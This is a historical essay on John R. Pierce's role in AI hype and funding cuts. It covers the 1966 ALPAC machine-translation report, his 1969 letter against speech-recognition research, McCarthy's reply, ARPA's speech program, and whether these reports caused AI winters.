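# John R. Pierce in the History of AI Hype, Backlash and AI Winters

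## Machine translation and what the ALPAC report said

John Robinson Pierce (1910–2002) was an American electrical engineer who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories for 35 years, finally as executive director of communications research. He appears in histories of artificial intelligence because of two short texts. In 1966 a committee he chaired reported that useful machine translation (translation by computer) did not exist and would not exist soon. In 1969 he published a scathing letter about research on speech recognition. Writers often cite both as early causes of an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI research that people usually blame on inflated promises.

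Pierce made his name with other work. *John Robinson Pierce*, a memoir by David, Mathews and Noll for the National Academy of Sciences, calls him the father of communications satellites. He pushed for Echo, the balloon that relayed a recorded message from President Eisenhower in 1960, and then for Telstar. In 1948 he had published a paper with Claude Shannon and Bernard Oliver on sending speech as digits. He also named the transistor. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *John Robinson Pierce* also credits him with leading the team that developed the device, but David and colleagues, who knew him, credit him only with the name.

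Pierce came to translation as an outsider with high standing in science. He had belonged to the National Academy of Sciences since 1955, and he received the National Medal of Science in 1963, the year before the committee first met. He was used to deciding which research deserved money, and he was blunt about it. One of the lines he is remembered for is "Artificial intelligence is mostly real stupidity."

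### Why the agencies paid for Russian

The US government wanted to know what Soviet scientists were doing, but most American scientists could not read Russian. For about a decade before Pierce's committee met, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation funded research on using computers to translate Russian.

A demonstration at IBM's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954 brought machine translation to public attention. The historian John Hutchins (2004) reconstructs it in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Léon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials and now ran Georgetown University's language institute, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. IBM supplied a 701 computer and a programmer,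 and Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin handled the linguistics. An operator who knew no Russian keyed in Russian sentences in Roman letters, and the machine printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

The dictionary held 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. Each item had at most two English equivalents and a few numerical codes. Six rules checked the codes on neighbouring items and then either picked one of the two equivalents or reversed the word order. For example, the stem *ugl-* had the equivalents "coal" and "angle". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

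The procedure was real and it ran, but Garvin had chosen the words, codes and sentences to fit each other. Most of the sixty-odd sentences were short statements about chemistry in a handful of patterns ("They prepare TNT out of coal"). None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Adding vocabulary would have produced little more than additional chemistry sentences in the same patterns. Hutchins concludes that Garvin wrote dictionary entries and codes specially for the demonstration's showier sentences on politics and law, which the journalists preferred.

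The newspapers reported how small the experiment was, but also Dostert's forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that they took this line word for word from IBM's press release. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported Dostert's estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules, compared with six in the demonstration.

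Georgetown did not get its first grant until June 1956, by which time Soviet researchers had also taken up machine translation. The grant was $100,000, of which $65,000 was CIA money passed through the National Science Foundation. Within months the enlarged Georgetown team had dropped the 1954 coding scheme and started again.

### The committee and its question

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies for a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), has 34 pages of main text and twenty appendices.

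Besides Pierce, the report's signatories were the psychologist John B. Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. (Another linguist, Charles Hockett, resigned before the writing began.) Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had left the field disillusioned, which can be seen as a source of bias or as a sign of expertise. No committee member was building a translation system at the time, but several people who were, including Garvin, gave evidence.

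The committee accepted two reasons for funding research on language processing. An agency could fund it as science, if the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission. Or it could fund it for practical results, if the research clearly promised early savings, much better performance or a way to meet an operational need. Agencies had provided most of the money so far in the hope of practical results, so the committee judged machine translation by those results. It examined how the government already got its translations, how long they took and what they cost. Hutchins describes this as rejecting the scientific justification, which seems too strong, because the committee returned to that justification when it recommended funding linguistics.

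ALPAC defined machine translation as converting machine-readable text into useful text in another language, with no human translation or editing. By that definition, the committee wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect."

ALPAC's definition is strict. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio was then producing about 100,000 words of computer-translated Russian a day, but none of it counted because people corrected every page. Georgetown had also resorted to postediting (correction of machine-translated text by a person) when it tried to produce usable output in 1962, after eight years of work. The postedited translation took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The strictness is defensible on practical grounds, because if someone who reads Russian has to go through the whole text anyway, the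 buyer needs to know whether that person would have been quicker without the machine.

The committee thought sudden success in full machine translation "very unlikely" but did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. Yngve agreed that unedited output served no useful purpose at the time, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday be feasible and economical, once researchers had basic knowledge they still lacked.

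### Quality, and the cost of fixing it

Carroll ran the committee's main experiment on translation quality. He took passages from a 1960 Soviet book, *Mashina i Mysl'* (Machine and Thought), in six English translations, three by people and three by machines. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian well rated every sentence. Each rater saw the sentences in shuffled order and only one translation of each.

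Raters scored intelligibility from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). Fidelity was harder to measure, so Carroll did it indirectly. Raters got what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original, or a careful English translation if they knew no Russian, and scored how much this second text added. A high score meant the first translation had lost a lot of the meaning.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a sentence's general idea was intelligible "only after considerable study". Every machine translation was significantly worse than every human one, although some individual machine sentences scored higher than some human ones. The fidelity scores and reading times followed almost exactly the same pattern. The human translation that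 scored 8.21 had been dictated quickly, yet it was statistically no worse than the careful published translation that scored 8.30. This suggested that having a person dictate a translation into a recorder was a cheap alternative to using a computer.

The committee also cited a test that was closer to how people read papers than shuffled sentences were. D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research tested readers on whole documents. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Postediting reduced these gaps to 11 and 13 percent.

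The postediting study was smaller and its results were less clear. Twenty-three translators each translated one excerpt from a Soviet book and corrected machine output for another excerpt from the same book. Eight found postediting harder than ordinary translation, six found it about the same, eight found it easier, and one was undecided between "about the same" and "easier". The translators averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, but the four fastest slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they postedited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5.

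The main text turned this into a remark that postediting took as long as translation, alongside a long quotation from the translator R. T. Beyer, who compared the machine output to pidgin English. Hutchins complains that ALPAC played up the negative side of an inconclusive study. He has a point, although the committee added that, by the Air Force's own figures, its staff postedited faster than they translated.

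### Delays, prices and idle translators

At the Foreign Technology Division, the average machine-translated document took 109 days from receipt to delivery, and a high-priority one took 44, even though speed was supposed to be the machine's advantage. The delays came from queues between steps rather than from the computer, as documents waited for posteditors and for someone to put the figures and equations back in. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used part-time human translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

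To compare costs, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts needed 11 million words of Russian a year. It offered the estimates "with diffidence", and the figure for translators with computer-made glossaries is especially rough because it is based on reported time savings rather than on an actual budget.

| Method | Estimated yearly cost | Quality, as ALPAC rated it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | $440,000 | Good |
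| Postedited machine output | $400,000 | Fair |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Unedited machine output | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

Elsewhere the committee was less careful. It wrote that the Joint Publications Research Service could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, which is true only if one compares $16 per thousand *English* words with $36 per thousand *Russian* words. At ALPAC's own conversion rate of 1.35 English words per Russian word, the service's price was $21.60 per thousand Russian words, or 60 percent of the Air Force figure. That is still a large saving, and the Air Force was not getting better text for the higher price. Seven editors ranked ten unlabelled translations and on the whole preferred the service's,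 although with five documents from each source the difference was not statistically significant.

Unedited output looks like a bargain in the table, so the committee worked out when it would pay. The saving per thousand words is

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay with overheads, N is the number of readers, and T_H and T_M are the hours it takes to read a thousand words of each. ALPAC set C_H at $21.60, C_M at $7.63, W at $10, T_H at 0.08 and T_M at 0.16. With one reader, machine translation saves $13.17. With eighteen, it loses money because the extra reading time costs more than the cheaper translation saves. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of most documents, which ALPAC considered nearly decisive.

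The principle is sound, but the inputs are questionable. The number of copies doesn't show how many people read a translation, and the same committee worried about translations that nobody read. The doubled reading time was measured on Carroll's shuffled sentences. Using the 21 percent slowdown that Orr and Small measured raises the break-even point from 18 readers to between 65 and 85, depending on whether "slower" refers to time or speed. Raw output would then have made sense for a fair number of documents, if readers could accept understanding less of them.

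The practical case for machine translation was weak mainly because there was no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The employment office in Washington had more than 500 registered as looking for work. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee had not met any intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translators. A scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee said it was "puzzled" that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise a small, economically depressed trade of fewer than 5,000 people.

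### The 1954 sentences again

The best-known pages of the report are samples of machine translation. The committee printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as translated by four recent systems. One system left dozens of Russian words untranslated, and another gave alternative translations ("the world/peace", "onion/bow"). In one version the guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". The committee then listed sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and invited readers to notice that the older output was more readable.

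Hutchins calls this comparison invalid. The 1954 program was a demonstration built around the sentences it translated, while the later systems were given text they had not been prepared for. He adds in his 1996 review that two of the four later systems were still experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention.

The comparison is worthless as a measure of progress between 1954 and 1964, but the committee may not have meant it as one. It labelled the early sentences as "simple, or selected" text and called such results "deceptively encouraging". On that reading, the two sets of samples show that people could learn little about performance on ordinary material from a good demonstration on chosen material. Hutchins's own account of how Garvin put the sentences together supports this point. The committee should still have told readers that the program could translate almost nothing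 beyond those sentences.

At this point in the report, Pierce's draft of 4 May 1965, written for what he called the NAS-NRC committee (National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council), defended the field's pioneers against accusations of fraud. If they had not recognised how hard the goal would prove, he wrote, "we cannot agree with a commentator who characterized them as charlatans and crooks." The draft does not name the commentator, and the published report omits the sentence. Two of the other changes were corrections that favoured machine translation. The draft said postediting took longer than translation, while the final text says it took as long, and the Air Force's average delay fell from about 180 days in the draft to 109 in the report.

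Hutchins's other main criticism is that ALPAC looked only at the needs of the US government, and almost only at translation from Russian into English. It did not ask what companies trading across borders, or countries with several official languages, might want. This limit was part of the assignment, since the agencies had asked for advice on their own programmes. But the committee did look abroad when it suited the argument. It studied the translation office of the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, which worked among four official languages, and took from it an idea for helping translators. It did not consider that such an office might have much more use for machine translation than the US government did.

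### What it recommended, and the money

The committee recommended funding two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted supported as science and not judged by any foreseeable contribution to practical translation. The second was work on improving translation, including ways to measure quality, faster human translation, fewer delays, checks on whether anyone read the translations, and better reference works.

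This second programme included computers as tools for translators. At a West German armed forces agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the terms they needed and a computer printed a glossary for that text. In a small trial, translation took 66 percent longer on average without the glossary, and using it reduced errors by a third. ALPAC wrote that such aids needed "good engineering" most of all.

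Before publication, some at the academy worried that readers would miss the distinction and cut off support for computational linguistics along with machine translation. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement, which went out with the report under a covering letter of July 1966. He proposed that the National Science Foundation support four or five centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 to $3 million a year. He argued that the work had to be fairly large in scale because small experiments with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive. The sum excluded work aimed at immediate practical use.

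ALPAC estimated that government agencies had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years, or about $2 million a year. (Pierce's draft had said $15 million.) Hutchins thinks spending on machine translation research in the United States was closer to $12 to $13 million. The $20 million includes $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider directly related, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, and Air Force grants of which perhaps two thirds went to computer equipment.

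On either figure, Pierce was asking for more per year for computational linguistics than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year, and on Hutchins's figure about twice as much. Comparison with the average makes his request look somewhat more generous than it was, because spending had grown. In fiscal 1964 the Air Force, Army and Navy together reported about $2.4 million, excluding the National Science Foundation's grants. His proposal would therefore have kept research on language and computers at roughly the scale it had reached, or a little below, but without the promise of a working translator, which had brought in most of the money.

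## The 1969 letter against speech recognition research

Three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce criticized speech recognition, the attempt to make machines turn spoken words into text or commands. "Whither Speech Recognition?" was a letter of about two pages, printed in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. Pierce wrote it alone and presented no experiments or cost tables. The letter is much ruder than the committee's report and covers more fields. ALPAC had dealt with translation and the study of language. Pierce now complained that lavish funding since Sputnik had encouraged strange behaviour in speech recognition and also in fields "such as space, artificial intelligence, and cybernetics."

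By 1969, speech recognition had produced only small results despite large promises. In 1952 Bell Labs built Audrey, a six-foot rack of vacuum tubes that recognised spoken digits. It got 97 percent of them right for a single speaker, according to *Speech Recognition*, IEEE lecture slides on the history of the technology. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who soon afterwards ran the computing office of the US defence research agency ARPA, estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM.

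### What Pierce argued

Pierce began by arguing that speech recognition attracted money in much the same way as trips to the moon, cancer cures, and plans to make gasoline out of water or collect gold from seawater. He wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." The moon was an odd example, since Apollo 11 had landed there three months earlier. The linguist Mark Liberman (2010), in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, suggests that Pierce was thinking of moon trips as a business, which would still have been a poor investment. In this part of the letter, Pierce made an accusation about motives but gave no names, grants or sums to support it.

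He then suggested that some researchers wanted a computer that could win Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought this was a bad guide to progress because a program can fool people without understanding anything. His example was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's mid-1960s program, which picked out keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's remarks into a therapist's questions. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, quotes Pierce's comment that artful deceit is "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science." ALPAC had made a similar but milder point about demonstrations on chosen sentences.

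Pierce also doubted that anyone needed to talk to a computer. He compared doing so to steering a car with reins and shouts of "gee" and "haw", and said that keyboards, punched cards, tapes and screens worked quite well.

Pierce's main scientific argument was that people understand speech partly by guessing, using their general sense of what a conversation is about. Many early recognisers tried to identify phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and build words out of them. Pierce thought this could not work for ordinary English, because speakers leave out or blur much of what listeners think they hear. He quoted William James, who had written in 1899 that memory supplies much of what we think we hear. Furui (2015) retells one of Pierce's examples in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that borrows the letter's title. On a noisy train, native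 speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker cannot, and since both hear the same sounds, the difference must lie in what they know.

Pierce concluded from this that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of the language comparable to a native speaker's. He said that this did not rule out machines that do less, and he went on to ask whether more limited uses of voice control might be worthwhile.

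He did not see any that would. By his estimate, researchers could get about 95 percent of words right with small vocabularies and a few speakers, and somewhat more with one speaker, but performance fell drastically outside those conditions. If a machine gets each digit right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a seven-digit telephone number right only about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷). Even at Audrey's 97 percent, about one number in five would be wrong, which is worse than a caller would do with a dial.

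Pierce was harshest about the last defence of the research, that people learned something about speech by doing it. He wrote that most people building recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his account, they built an elaborate system on a hunch, it did very little or failed for reasons nobody could work out, and no clear knowledge came of it. The work had been "an experience, not an experiment." He ended with questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they were in the field and what they could expect to accomplish, and left it "as an exercise for the reader" to apply the letter to pattern recognition in general.

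The letter is better evidence of what Pierce thought about artificial intelligence than his famous quip on the subject. In the letter, he objected to research that drew money through glamour and produced results nobody could interpret. The quip's origin is unclear. It circulates in more than one wording, and Church, who gives it as "Artificial intelligence is real stupidity," cites only Wikipedia. Pierce may well have said it, but without a date or a setting it is hard to know what he was objecting to.

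### McCarthy's draft reply

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and would later oppose Lighthill in public, drafted a reply in November 1969. He ran the AI project at Stanford, where Raj Reddy's group was working on speech with ARPA money, so he had a stake in the matter. He began by saying that he was answering more out of respect for Pierce's position among those who controlled research funds than for the arguments.

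He said he could not reply to the charge about suckers and glamour because Pierce had offered neither qualifications nor arguments. He agreed that a program that understands nothing can fool some people some of the time. He disagreed with Pierce about how useful it is to talk to computers, because most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

The most interesting part of the draft is his answer on the phonetic typewriter. McCarthy accepted that speakers often omit sounds and that typing what someone said in standard English often requires understanding. He then gave four reasons why this was less damaging than Pierce supposed:

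- Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone.
- A rough phonetic transcript might be good enough for a person to read or for another program to process.
- When someone is talking to a computer about a particular task, the program can know which messages would make sense, just as a human listener would.
- Research on meaning was also advancing, if even more slowly, and people could connect it to speech recognition when it was ready.

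The third reason is the strongest. Pierce had shown that listeners need context, and McCarthy replied that in a narrow task the designer can supply it in advance. This reply does not answer the case against the general typewriter, but it means that case hardly applies to the limited systems.

McCarthy's argument was weaker on whether the research produced knowledge. He contradicted Pierce's remark about mad inventors but admitted that he had not surveyed the field, so his claim was no better supported than Pierce's. He conceded that experimental results were often obscure and that the experimenters were often to blame. He wrote that computer science was a young experimental subject in which researchers had not yet worked out what a good experiment was. He wanted them to plan their work so that they would learn more than whether the method had worked. He also called Pierce's closing questions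 reasonable.

Pierce and McCarthy hardly differed about how well the machines performed. McCarthy, citing Reddy, reported that a PDP-10 computer could recognise a vocabulary of 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy, and he said that this was not good enough. *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (Vicens, 1969), a doctoral thesis from that April, had described research at the same laboratory. But McCarthy expected improvement. He thought speech might become economically useful for limited purposes, such as giving commands to a shared computer, with computers ten times as powerful, a screen showing users which words the machine had recognised, and a few years of program improvements.

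He was roughly right about that. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), a Bell Labs paper, dates useful, specific applications from the late 1970s but notes that machines still could not understand speech as well as people do. Pierce had judged the machines of 1969 fairly, but he gave no reason to think they would not improve.

McCarthy closed by criticizing Pierce personally. He called it disingenuous of Pierce to present the letter as an appeal to researchers, because its journalistic style suggested that he was addressing the people who funded them. He said that Pierce had already killed off speech recognition at Bell Labs, and that ALPAC had done "a hatchet job" on translation based on a study only slightly more scientific than the letter. The last charge is unfair, because ALPAC presented experiments and prices, whatever their faults, and the letter has nothing like them.

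Probably no one outside Stanford read this at the time. The surviving draft has gaps where Pierce's job title and the name of his committee should be, and there is no sign that the journal printed a finished version. Pierce returned to the subject in 1970 in a second piece, which Church cites alongside the letter. Neither Church nor Furui discusses that piece or any reply the journal may have printed with it, so the argument is known mostly through Pierce's words.

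### Bell Labs stops and ARPA starts

The letter is most clearly connected with a loss of funding at Pierce's own laboratory, Bell Labs. Furui writes that the view Pierce expressed in it stopped speech recognition research there, and that Itakura, a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it some years later. By late 1973 Bell Labs was again among the companies working in the field, along with IBM and Xerox, which suggests a gap of roughly four years or less.

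The letter and the halt in speech recognition work both look like results of Pierce's opinion, so the halt does not show that the letter persuaded anybody. As the executive in charge, Pierce could stop the work without publishing anything. McCarthy was already describing the work as dead within two months after the letter appeared.

In 1971, two years after the letter, ARPA began the Speech Understanding Research program, which cost $15 million according to IEEE's slides. Over five years, that comes to $3 million a year, 50% more than ALPAC's yearly figure for machine translation. This spending is hard to reconcile with Church's statement that the letter had "a chilling effect on funding for speech recognition."

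The program did start cautiously. ARPA asked a study group, led by Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University and including Licklider, whether a useful system was feasible. According to kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history that quotes the group's May 1971 report, the first proposal was for a 10,000-word vocabulary over the telephone by 1973. The group said that three years was not enough time. It thought five years gave "a reasonable chance of success" with about 1,000 words, an artificial grammar, a quiet room and cooperative speakers. The program would count only misunderstood requests as errors, not every wrong word.

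The group also wanted the laboratories to test their systems on public data of known structure, because otherwise nobody would be able to understand their claims. This was an early form of what people now call the common task method. kube-dojo presents the proposal as an answer to Pierce, but the history does not quote the group mentioning him, and McCarthy's draft shows that people inside the field had the same worry. Still, the proposal fits Pierce's complaint about experiences that were not experiments.

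### Harpy

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie-Mellon, where Reddy now worked, was the only system to meet the 1971 targets. It answered spoken requests for documents. The designers compiled the permitted sentences, with the pronunciations of their words, into a single network. When someone spoke, the program cut the sound into segments averaging 50 milliseconds, compared each segment with 98 stored templates, and searched the network for the path that fitted best. It could therefore recognize only sentences that the network allowed. McCarthy's third reason had relied on the same idea, that a program for a narrow task can be designed around what a sensible message looks like.

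| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | About 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sentences |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Speed | A few times real time | 80 times real time |

The last row, which IEEE's slides give as "95%, but 80x real time", looks like a failure because Harpy ran on a much slower computer than the study group had assumed. Carnegie-Mellon's computer carried out 0.35 million instructions a second, compared with the assumed 100 million. At 80 times real time, Harpy needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, so the assumed computer would easily have kept up with the speaker. It is less clear that Harpy met the goals for speakers and tuning. Five speakers are not obviously "many", and kube-dojo notes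 that later accounts disagree about whether 20 to 30 sentences of tuning was slight.

The other systems did worse. IEEE's slides list Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie-Mellon, at 74 percent accuracy, Bolt, Beranek and Newman's system at 44 percent and the System Development Corporation's at 24 percent. The gap between the two Carnegie-Mellon systems is smaller than it looks, since Hearsay-II's 74 percent matches its result on a more complex grammar. On the simpler grammar kube-dojo uses to compare it with Harpy, Hearsay-II made errors of meaning about 16 percent of the time.

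Pierce could have kept his opinion after seeing Harpy. Carnegie-Mellon estimated that processing cost about five dollars a sentence, which was expensive compared with typing, and users could only talk to the system about documents. But his letter had criticized speech recognition researchers for being unable to say what they had achieved, and Carnegie-Mellon had accepted a target five years ahead and could show, line by line, how far it had met it.

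### Context without understanding

A different line of work turned out to matter more for his claim about the phonetic typewriter. Throughout the 1970s a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek, working without ARPA money, treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given the sounds A, the machine looks for the word sequence W that makes

P(W) × P(A | W)

as large as possible. P(A | W) is the chance of hearing those sounds if the speaker said those words. P(W) is the chance that anyone would say those words at all, whatever the sounds were. In the commonest version, the designers estimate P(W) by counting in a large body of text how often each word follows the two words before it.

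P(W) reduces Pierce's guessing from context to counting. If two phrases sound alike, the machine picks the one that people say more often, without using the meaning of either. By 1997 a customer could buy Dragon NaturallySpeaking for $695, spend 45 minutes training it, and dictate 100 words a minute from a vocabulary of 23,000. It served one speaker at a time and users had to correct its mistakes, so it was not quite the machine Pierce had called impossible, but it came much closer than he had given readers reason to expect from a program without a native speaker's intelligence.

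Pierce was right that sounds alone are not enough, and for a long time he was right about the limits of speech recognition. Furui wrote in 2015 that useful systems were everywhere but still fell well short of people. Pierce was mistaken to assume that only something like human understanding could supply the missing context. Even people close to the research did not foresee the alternative. Bill Benzon, who summarised the ARPA program's technical reports for a journal in the 1970s, recalled in a comment on Liberman's post that great strides came within a decade by "rather different methods" from those he had been reading about.

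### How the program ended

Accounts differ on when ARPA's program ended and whether the agency cut it short. Church reproduces a Wikipedia list of AI winters with an entry for 1971–75 about the agency's "frustration" with the program at Carnegie-Mellon. In *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, Lea, who worked at one of the participating laboratories, dates the sponsorship from 1971 to 1976. The later date is more convincing, since the study group had planned for five years and the laboratories demonstrated their systems in September 1976. ARPA may have been frustrated well before then, but the program lasted the planned five years. The agency then declined to fund more work of the same kind.

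ARPA's reasons for stopping the funding are less certain. Liberman tells a story about an official who barked at a speech-driven chess program, but an anecdote can't explain a decision about a research program of this size. Little connects the decision with Pierce, whose letter was seven years old by then and had not stopped the agency from starting the program. ARPA, by then called DARPA, resumed funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s.

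## Whether ALPAC and the Lighthill report caused AI winters

In the usual story of the first AI winter, researchers promised too much, official reviewers exposed them and governments stopped paying. In *A Brief History of AI* (2022), Toosi, Saboury and colleagues blame the ALPAC report and the survey of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council, which published it in 1973. They wrongly add that both reports mainly targeted research on artificial neural networks. ALPAC dealt with translation, and Lighthill was hardest on robots.

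Other writers give different dates and causes. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes an "AI spring" that lasted into the early 1970s. She attributes the winter that followed to the Lighthill report, an equally negative American defence study, and *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of an early kind of neural network. She leaves ALPAC out. A widely copied chronology dates the first winter from 1974 to 1980 and lists the failure of machine translation in 1966 as one of several smaller episodes. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh says he thinks those dates come more from online summaries than from scholarship.

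If the winter began in 1974, ALPAC came eight years too early to have started it. During those years, ARPA generously funded AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford.

### A phrase from 1984

Nobody in 1966 or 1973 spoke of an AI winter. The phrase became known through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel with a worst case in which, in five years, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, Japan had abandoned its Fifth Generation computer project, every start-up had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said that "some" called this the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", so he probably didn't coin the phrase.

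McDermott was describing a possible future, and he did not think even a milder version of it was likely. Mitchell quotes the scenario as a warning about a cyclical pattern but omits McDermott's doubts about it.

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA (the former ARPA), described some milder possibilities, including a retrenchment to where the field had been four or five years earlier, around 1980. He listed McDermott's winter separately, as the last and worst outcome. In the chronology that became standard, however, the field was just coming out of a winter around 1980. Ohlander's is only one opinion, and he worked for the funder, but his remarks suggest that people were not yet calling the 1970s a winter. By 1990 Donald Michie, who had run the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, was using the term for Britain after 1973.

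### What happened to the translation money

Mark Liberman has said that American funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than twenty years after ALPAC. Hutchins says, a little more cautiously, that the report ended *substantial* funding for some twenty years. Some accounts add that the National Research Council withdrew its support after spending $20 million. They confuse the council, which was the committee's parent body, with the agencies that paid for the research. Those agencies were the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, and ALPAC could only advise them.

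These agencies had begun to lose confidence before they read the advice. A journalist who covered the report in early 1967 wrote that sponsors had grown increasingly pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had reduced their spending. According to Hutchins, work at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, Harvard's project ended in 1964, and Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, received no funding after 1963. ALPAC did not meet until April 1964, so it can hardly have caused any of this.

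In 1967, Georgetown still had a project director, R. Ross Macdonald, who told the same journalist that freely usable machine translation would arrive in four to five years, perhaps sooner. He also admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the idea.

Two other projects continued for years after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. "Zero" is therefore too strong for the first nine years, unless both projects were funded entirely by private money, which seems unlikely. The Texas project restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens, which fits the weaker claim that the government had largely lost interest. People also kept using existing systems. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations from Russian, which were no cheaper than human translations but arrived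 much sooner.

ALPAC probably did more to keep money away than to start the decline. As a National Academy of Sciences report, it gave later officials a respectable reason to refuse funding. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". At a 1984 conference on computational linguistics, Margaret King introduced a panel titled "When is the next ALPAC report due?" Researchers would hardly have still been worrying about such a report eighteen years later if they had blamed the loss of money on a gradual change of opinion in Washington.

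The funding the field lost because of the ALPAC report is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the agencies would have spent without it. Even Hutchins, one of ALPAC's main critics, agrees that the translations were poor and did not appear to justify the spending.

### What Lighthill wrote

Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician who had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment and had not worked in AI. Brian Flowers, the chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to him in September 1971. Mitchell says that the British government commissioned the report, but *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) says that Flowers asked for it on a personal basis and that not even the council commissioned it. Michie also says that the council's own computing committee had meanwhile reviewed the field and, in June 1972, published a plan to increase support for machine intelligence. Michie had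 a grievance, since he lost his main project because of Lighthill's report. But if he is right about the plan, British policy was moving towards more spending on AI when Lighthill intervened, whereas American spending on translation was already falling when ALPAC met.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him before he wrote the report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one and mentions worries about cost. Haigh goes further and says the report was commissioned to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. Steering Lighthill is not quite the same as ordering him to reach a verdict, but either makes the report less of an independent cause, because if Flowers already wanted to cut funding, Lighthill only gave him an argument for it.

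In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill openly described his survey as showing how AI appears to "a lay person after two months" of reading, conversation and letters. Agar found a claim for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. Lighthill's report also lists about fifty people, including McCarthy and Minsky, which weakens Michie's complaint that Lighthill had consulted too few experts.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts:

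- **A, advanced automation:** programs for practical jobs, such as reading printed characters or guiding missiles.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** models of how brains work and how people and animals behave.
- **B, bridge activity:** work meant to join the other two in a general science of intelligence. Its main form was building robots, so the letter could stand for either.

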